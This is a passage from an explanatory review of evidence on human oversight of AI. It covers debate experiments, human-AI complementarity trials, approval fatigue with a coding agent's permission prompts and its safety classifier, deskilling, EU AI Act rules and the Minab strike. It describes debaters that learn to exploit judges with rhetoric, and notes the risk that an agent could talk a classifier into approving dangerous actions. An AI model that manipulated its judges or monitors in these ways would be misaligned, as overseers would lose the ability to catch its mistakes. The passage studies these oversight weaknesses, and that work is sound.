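In all these experiments, the debaters on both sides had the same instructions and similar styles. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only one side uses rhetoric designed to exploit a judge's weaknesses. They had language models write debates about four detective stories with known culprits, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had to stick to facts from the story.

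There were 68 debates, four ordinary ones and 64 in which one side used one of four styles:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to the facts it presented at the start.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: the debater uses legal or forensic language that adds nothing to the argument.
- Verbosity: the debater uses more words and supporting detail than the argument needs.

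The 369 participants each read one debate and chose a culprit without seeing the story. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = .002), with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, since only about 75 people saw each style.

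Liu and colleagues first screened these debates on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the side using the style and none switched away, and they rewrote the failures until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected to work on AI judges, and ordinary padding or jargon might sway them less. But training also selects whatever persuades the judge, so the screening crudely imitates what a developer might do by accident.

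The styles shifted judges towards the side using them without making judges less accurate overall. The researchers gave the styles to the truthful side as often as to its opponent. The published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used a style and about 43% when its opponent did. Across all the manipulated debates, judges were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% in the ordinary debates.

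These tricks would reduce accuracy if dishonest debaters used them more often than honest ones. If only one side uses them, and that side is dishonest in a share $q$ of debates, the expected loss is about $8.6 \times (2q-1)$ points. The loss is zero when $q$ is a half, 4.3 points when it is three-quarters, and 8.6 points when only dishonest debaters use the tricks. Dishonest debaters might need them more. But if the tricks win debates, training would reward honest debaters for learning them too, and nobody in this experiment read a debate in which both sides used them.

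The 51.4% is arguably more troubling than the 8.6 points, because it means that judges of ordinary debates did no better than chance. But it comes from only 72 people and four debates. The experiment also had no group that judged without a debate and none that judged with a consultant, so it can't show whether debate was worse than those alternatives.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the truthful side may have had a stronger case in the two where it spoke first. The styles also seem to have helped only the second speaker. In ordinary debates, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 67% when the first speaker used a style and 50% when the second speaker did. A side that is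 already winning may have little to gain from rhetoric, though the small number of ordinary debates makes this uncertain.

Warning judges about tricks might not help much. People who correctly identified which side was using a style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit, presumably because that side was right half the time.

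### When both sets of results could be true

Truth can have an advantage in a debate while style also has an effect. Let $t$ be the advantage of arguing for the right answer, and let $s_h$ and $s_d$ be what style adds to the honest and dishonest sides. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge chooses correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(t+s_h-s_d))}$$

If both sides use equally effective rhetoric, $s_h$ and $s_d$ cancel. If only the dishonest side uses it, the judge is more likely to choose the honest side only when $t$ is larger than $s_d$. Liu and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.37 in these units. Khan and colleagues found 88% accuracy, which corresponds to a $t$ of about 2.0, so a 0.37 effect favoring the dishonest debater would reduce accuracy only to about 84%. Carro and colleagues found 58% accuracy, which corresponds to a $t$ of about 0.3, and the same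 effect would reduce it to 49%. The calculation assumes that a style has the same effect on different judges and questions, which nobody has tested. But it shows that a trick with little effect on one debate could change the outcome of another.

Access to evidence is the most plausible explanation for what makes $t$ large. The two experiments with accuracy above 80% let debaters support their claims with verified quotations from a text, and neither Carro and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues offered anything similar. In the detective debates, neither side could invent facts, so there were few lies to refute. The dishonest side argued for a false conclusion from true facts, much as GPT-4o did when it promoted conspiracies using accurate information. Judges can use a quotation to detect an invented fact, but not to settle which of two suspects a set of true facts points to. The claim that lies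 are hard to defend may therefore be right about false statements but much less reliable about misleading interpretations.

The experiments also differed in their judges. Michael and colleagues gave theirs feedback after every debate, and Khan and colleagues dropped the weakest. The judges of the detective stories were online workers who had one practice round and then read a single debate. If these differences affected the results, that would fit Irving and Askell's guess that debate works only above some threshold of ability. But the better-prepared judges also had the verified quotations, so the existing experiments can't separate the effect of the judges from that of the quotations.

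More capable models could raise or lower $t$. The tournament suggests that truth's advantage grows with the debaters' skill, but its judge was an AI and its debaters are now old models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games, in which debate had the highest success rate but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both kept speeches short, which removes much of AI's advantage over human persuaders. Without a length limit, a dishonest model could make more claims than its opponent has time to answer or the judge has patience to check.

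Debaters may also learn tricks in training that no researcher would think to write into a prompt. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Researchers could test whether people are as vulnerable by showing them debates between models trained this way. Half the debates would include verified quotations, and the speaking order would vary within each question. A comparison group would answer the same questions with one ordinary AI assistant, to show whether debate helps enough to justify the extra effort.

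## Trials of people overseeing AI with AI help

Someone who checks an AI system's work with an AI assistant can do worse than the assistant would alone, by overruling it when it is right. Researchers therefore compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the assistant alone. A person and an assistant show complementarity when they judge better together than either does alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. Results from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Combinations tended to do worse when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something. They did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but usually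 did worse than the AI when it was better. Overseeing a capable model combines the two unfavourable conditions, since the task is a decision and the model is often better at it.

In 2024, the same limit appeared with critic models that OpenAI trained to point out flaws in other models' work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

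### Opportunity and risk

A pair can beat its better member only if the two make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often they do. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. Let $H$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $A$ be the same for the model. Then

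$$\text{opportunity} = P(H=1, A=0), \qquad \text{risk} = P(H=0, A=1)$$

The opportunity is the share of questions on which the human answer would correct the model's mistake. The risk is the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. For every 1,000 questions, the results were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
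|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 (opportunity) | 625 |
| People wrong | 155 (risk) | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

Someone who always knew which answer to use would get 780 questions right, or 78.0%. A real system has to guess which to use. Suppose it gives 200 of the questions to people, including 60 from the opportunity and 40 from the risk. It gains 60 right answers and loses 40, so accuracy rises from 65.3% to 67.3%. With 40 from the opportunity and 60 from the risk, accuracy would instead fall to 63.3%.

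The 78.0% ceiling is generous because it includes lucky guesses. On questions with two options, someone tossing a coin would correct about half of the model's mistakes. Since the model is wrong 34.7% of the time, the coin-tosser would correct it on about 17% of all questions, more than the raters' 12.7%, but no system could tell which tosses were right.

People's mistakes correlated at 0.41 with the model's, while Sonnet's and Gemini's correlated at 0.60 with each other. Shi and colleagues conclude that people add more new information than a second model would. They may be right, but people's careless random mistakes would also lower the correlation.

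### Deferring to a model that is usually right

An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed to show complementarity, because people who discussed difficult questions with a language model answered them better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of these conversations, all about factual questions. People who sent no messages did best, and those who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up with the wrong one (5.6).

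Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows. Together they are right 79% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), although the person never catches a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. If the model improves to 99%, the same person adds only 0.3 percentage points. The evidence for this strategy is indirect, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. On questions about long stories that people had no time to read, conversation length made no difference.

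In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it and 73% for those who also read an argument for each option.

The main trial gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

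People with this guidance were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone. The guidance may have been too weak to help. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, is a less complete explanation because these people spent time checking.

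Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose people who research GPT-4's answers find a problem with half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure of an answer should become 85% sure after finding nothing, and only 23% sure after finding a problem. Their confidence in wrong answers would then average about 54%, down from 75%. In the trial it rose, so people seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing. But there were only 12 wrong answers, so misleading material online about a few topics could account for much of the rise.

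### The same mark under two labels

These trials don't show whether people would have trusted the same answer less if it had come from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. The suggestion was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair mark was 2.

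The experiment found deference to AI only when the marks were too harsh. Teachers corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as an algorithm's rather than a colleague's. The teachers' own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark with the algorithm label and 1.4 points with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. For lenient marks, the average errors were 1.8 points with the algorithm label and 1.9 with the colleague label, which is no clear difference.

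Teachers deferred only in part. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been off by 3 points, and teachers removed roughly half of that error under either label. Anyone who read the list could work out the fair mark, so the study is a good test of the label's influence but a poor guide to how people handle errors that are hard to find.

It is less clear why the teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh algorithm seems competent. But teachers in both versions rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm, and did so only after choosing their own mark. The effect was clearest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Similarly, participants in the study by Beck and colleagues accepted more wrong figures if they had a favourable view of AI.

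Professionals can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, though the two overlapped.

Radiologists can form their own opinion from a scan, but freelancers given a sentence in Lojban have little knowledge of their own to check GPT-4's answer against. This may explain why the radiologists trusted the AI too little and the freelancers trusted it too much, and it fits the older finding that people favour their own estimate once they have one. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is best to give most cases either to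 a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used an AI's confidence to decide which cases should go to people and which to the AI. They had online raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged the same sentences. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

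The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority of raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while the raters' was 71.3%. Letting the raters decide those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

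They then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) had warned that help can raise average accuracy while making people less accurate whenever the assistant is wrong. Researchers therefore need to examine those cases separately.

The team compared ten groups of raters, nine of which saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. Seeing just the search results and selected quotations was the only help that clearly raised accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. When the fact-checker was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters with the evidence were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% without help.

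Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Raters who saw one argument for each verdict, a very short form of debate, did no better than those without help.

Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when groups of raters who were shown evidence decided the uncertain sentences. The increase may partly reflect practice, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters without help had improved enough to bring the combined system's accuracy to 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the fact-checker's full report, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

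Confidence-based routing also prevents people from correcting some of the fact-checker's mistakes, because they never review the sentences it is more confident about. The published figures imply that about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were on those sentences, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending every sentence to people would not solve this, since the fact-checker was more accurate than they were on the sentences it was confident about.

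### Wider tests and lost corrections

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, using questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. Dividing the questions by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

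On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer those it had high confidence in and leave the rest to people. This helped with some factual questions but not with detecting deception. For a conversation in which an AI might be misleading someone about gardening, the questions left to people were about gardening and never about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

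Shi and colleagues revised both methods. They showed one set of raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. For another set, Gemini split the task into parts, explained how each part served the overall aim, and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But people were now right about different questions:

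| Per 1,000 questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Total right | 625 | 617 |

With Sonnet's help, the share of Sonnet's mistakes that people corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, the share for Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The assisted answers were therefore less useful for oversight, even where they were more accurate overall. Always choosing the right source would give an accuracy of only about 72.4% with Sonnet's suggestions, compared with 78.0% without them. People also recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

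Putting the suggestions in random order did not stop people from following Sonnet's mistakes. On lie-detection questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion picked the right one. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so perhaps the reasons it gave for the wrong answer were more convincing. Gemini often left people little to do, filling in 96% of the subtasks on questions about different cultures.

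Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups do not establish that the help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also very small. Both kinds of help appeared to raise accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 points, but only 13 people had answered those questions without help. On a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. The assistant could not search the web, but the version of Sonnet used for comparison could, so "Sonnet wrong" does not always mean that people saw wrong advice.

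Data-processing errors nearly distorted the results as well. At first, some questions had about seven answers from people without help but only three from people with it. Larger groups vote more accurately, so help looked worse than it was. On the cultural questions, the software also discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of those given with Gemini's help. This accounted for most of the advantage Gemini's help first seemed to have.

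The researchers also tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help to see whether a system could choose between the human and AI answers. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Sonnet's stated confidence partly predicted its mistakes, as it was higher for the right answer in about 73% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. But people without help were also wrong on 63% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, so detecting a likely mistake doesn't mean a person can correct it.

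Shi and colleagues propose, among other remedies, asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. The freelancers who researched law, surgery and Lojban gave their own judgment first on every question, but their final answers were still no more accurate than GPT-4's. They may have known too little about the subjects for their first judgments to be worth protecting, so the remedy needs testing with people who can sometimes spot the AI's mistakes without help.

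## Human oversight of deployed systems

Researchers who run a trial know the right answers, so they can count how many of an AI's mistakes people catch. In ordinary use, the person checking the AI usually has other work to finish, and nobody keeps that count. The evidence comes instead from product records, hospital statistics and press reports.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and used the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an acceptance rate of 97%.

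Many users had also set up Claude Code to show them fewer permission requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that automatically allowed some commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People give Claude more freedom as they gain experience with it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic compared newer and more experienced users. Blockchain News reported that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and instead monitored the work as a whole, intervening when something looked wrong.

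Other explanations are possible. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some people may have been setting up the product the way they preferred. People who dislike working with an agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions. And people also interrupt to add instructions, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake.

### Why the approval rate says little about care

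If nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them. Let $d$ be the share of commands that are dangerous, $h$ the share of dangerous commands the user rejects, and $f$ the share of harmless ones the user rejects. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - dh - (1-d)f$$

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users reject 3% of harmless commands for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a different approach. The published 97% approval rate would then be consistent with users catching every dangerous command (96.9% approved) or none of them (97.0% approved).

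Anthropic thinks the rate suggests that users click reflexively, and notes that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That shows they don't approve everything, but even attentive users would reject more plans than commands, because a plan is where they are most likely to find that Claude has misunderstood what they want.

Measuring $h$ requires commands that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. The published counts imply the following results:

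| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, catching 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. Having the testers review every command as well would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

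Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline that psychologists find when people watch for rare targets over long periods, since dangerous commands were also rare. But people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so part of the decline could come from differences between the testers who saw a dangerous command early and those who saw one late.

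The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so they may have cared less than a developer whose own database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and didn't publish how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Without that figure, we can't tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or had become reluctant to reject anything. Planting dangerous commands in real projects, with users' consent, and recording how often users approve those commands and reject harmless ones would give a much better estimate.

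Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

### What Anthropic changed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit the project without review, and the classifier checks actions that could do more damage. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, a protection that human reviewers seldom have.

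The classifier's fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders the blocked actions. In Anthropic's early tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

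When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A developer could instead send every blocked action to a person. Suppose 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of those and 0.4% of the rest. The person would see about 49 commands, nine of them dangerous, instead of all 10,000. They would not see the one dangerous command the classifier missed, but experiments on rare targets suggest that they would catch a larger share of the dangerous commands they did see, because those would be less rare.

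### Doctors' unaided skill after using AI

A person who works with AI for months may also become worse at the task without it. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some now use software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021.

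The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that doctors who get used to the software's help become less motivated and focused when it is off.

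A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 (including those with AI) in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

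The patients' recorded ages don't explain the drop in adenoma detection. Across both periods, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone would cause a six-point fall only if the share of older patients fell by about 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second period also had more men, which should have raised the detection rate. Unrecorded differences between the patients are harder to rule out. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. That could mean the patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the software made up for only part of a loss of skill.

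After the centres introduced the software, the date of the appointment determined whether a doctor used it. This allows a fair comparison between colonoscopies with and without AI in the second period, but not between the second period and the first. To compare the two periods fairly, the researchers would have needed data from similar centres that had not adopted AI during the same months.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than adenoma detection. The six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.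 The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment for patient differences, the two periods without AI did not clearly differ.

The Norwegian study also compared different periods, and some of the less experienced doctors took about two years to finish, so they may have improved through practice. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies, which is that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

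Neither study measured how often doctors found growths the software missed. That rate matters most for oversight, because a person supervising an AI has to notice its mistakes while still using it.

### What Article 14 asks of providers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly and, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 14* page, "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

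For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as facial images, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, stresses that a second person who merely countersigns the first one's decision would not satisfy this rule. Two people working separately could still make the same mistake, because both start from the match the system proposed.

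The Article 14 duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. Systems covered by EU product-safety laws have until August 2028.

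Critics doubt that making people aware of automation bias will achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause over-reliance. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer must clear in an hour. The analysis also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

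Older evidence supports the critics, since urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention did nothing to stop their performance from declining. But nobody has tested the measures that providers will adopt under Article 14, and some may do more than warn people. For example, an interface could show overseers how often the system has been wrong in similar cases.

Another proposal, which *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* takes from the researcher Ben Green, is to make institutions responsible for oversight rather than rely on individual reviewers. An organisation would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate how it works in practice, subject to democratic review. Unlike a duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias, this would require evidence about whether they catch errors.

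### The strike on a school in Minab

The AI Act does not cover military systems. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

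The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still classified it as a military site. Satellite images showed separating walls by 2017 and a playground by 2018. One analyst reportedly noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. The old classification went into Maven, targeting software made by Palantir, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

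The officials blamed several things besides the outdated record. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air attack, which left less time to finalise targets, and Maven had reduced some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut US Central Command's civilian-harm prevention team from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

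Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying problems with it. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed people rather than AI, because people had supplied the outdated data. Maven also included Anthropic's model Claude. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The US commander said humans kept the final authority over targets.

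These accounts may be compatible. If staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence and Palantir thought that was the government's job, each side could have left the check to the other. This differs from the usual laboratory test of automation bias, in which a person sees a machine's answer and fails to correct it. The review process normally involved analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but if they all trusted the same database entry, they provided much less protection than the same number of independent checks would have.

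After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some. This suggests that an automated check was feasible, but not that it would have saved the school.

It remains unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. O'Connor compares it with a 1988 case in which the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship had no AI, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. To judge AI's part in Minab, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on the site, whether they looked at recent images and how often they rejected other targets. A single disaster also can't show whether Maven raised or lowered the rate of mistakes across the more than 1,000 targets hit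 that day.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because without those checks a military can't know whether its tools are helping.

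## What developers disclose about their feedback pipelines and what raters report

Developers decide how many raters judge each pair of answers, what instructions the raters read and how much time they get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described many of these choices in the papers on their early chat models but disclosed much less in later documents. Some of the missing details for 2025 and 2026 come from leaked instructions and interviews with raters.

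### How the early papers chose and checked raters

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested applicants before letting them label InstructGPT's training data, partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. The team also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without this test, and that group produced no training data. The untested raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and the tested raters 72.6%. The groups may have judged different answers, so the test could still have been useful, but these figures are no evidence that it made raters more consistent.

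OpenAI also checked whether its reward models had just learned the habits of particular raters. It divided the raters into five groups, trained models on four groups' labels at a time, and used them to predict the remaining group's choices. The models predicted new raters' choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. Most of what they learned was therefore common to all the raters. The experiment doesn't show whether the raters shared good judgment or a bias.

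Anthropic selected workers by their writing, which was easier to check than their labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They assessed about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data, looking mainly at how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. Kahneman and Klein's work on uneven skill gives some reason to doubt the guess, since a person can write well and still miss a false claim about medicine.

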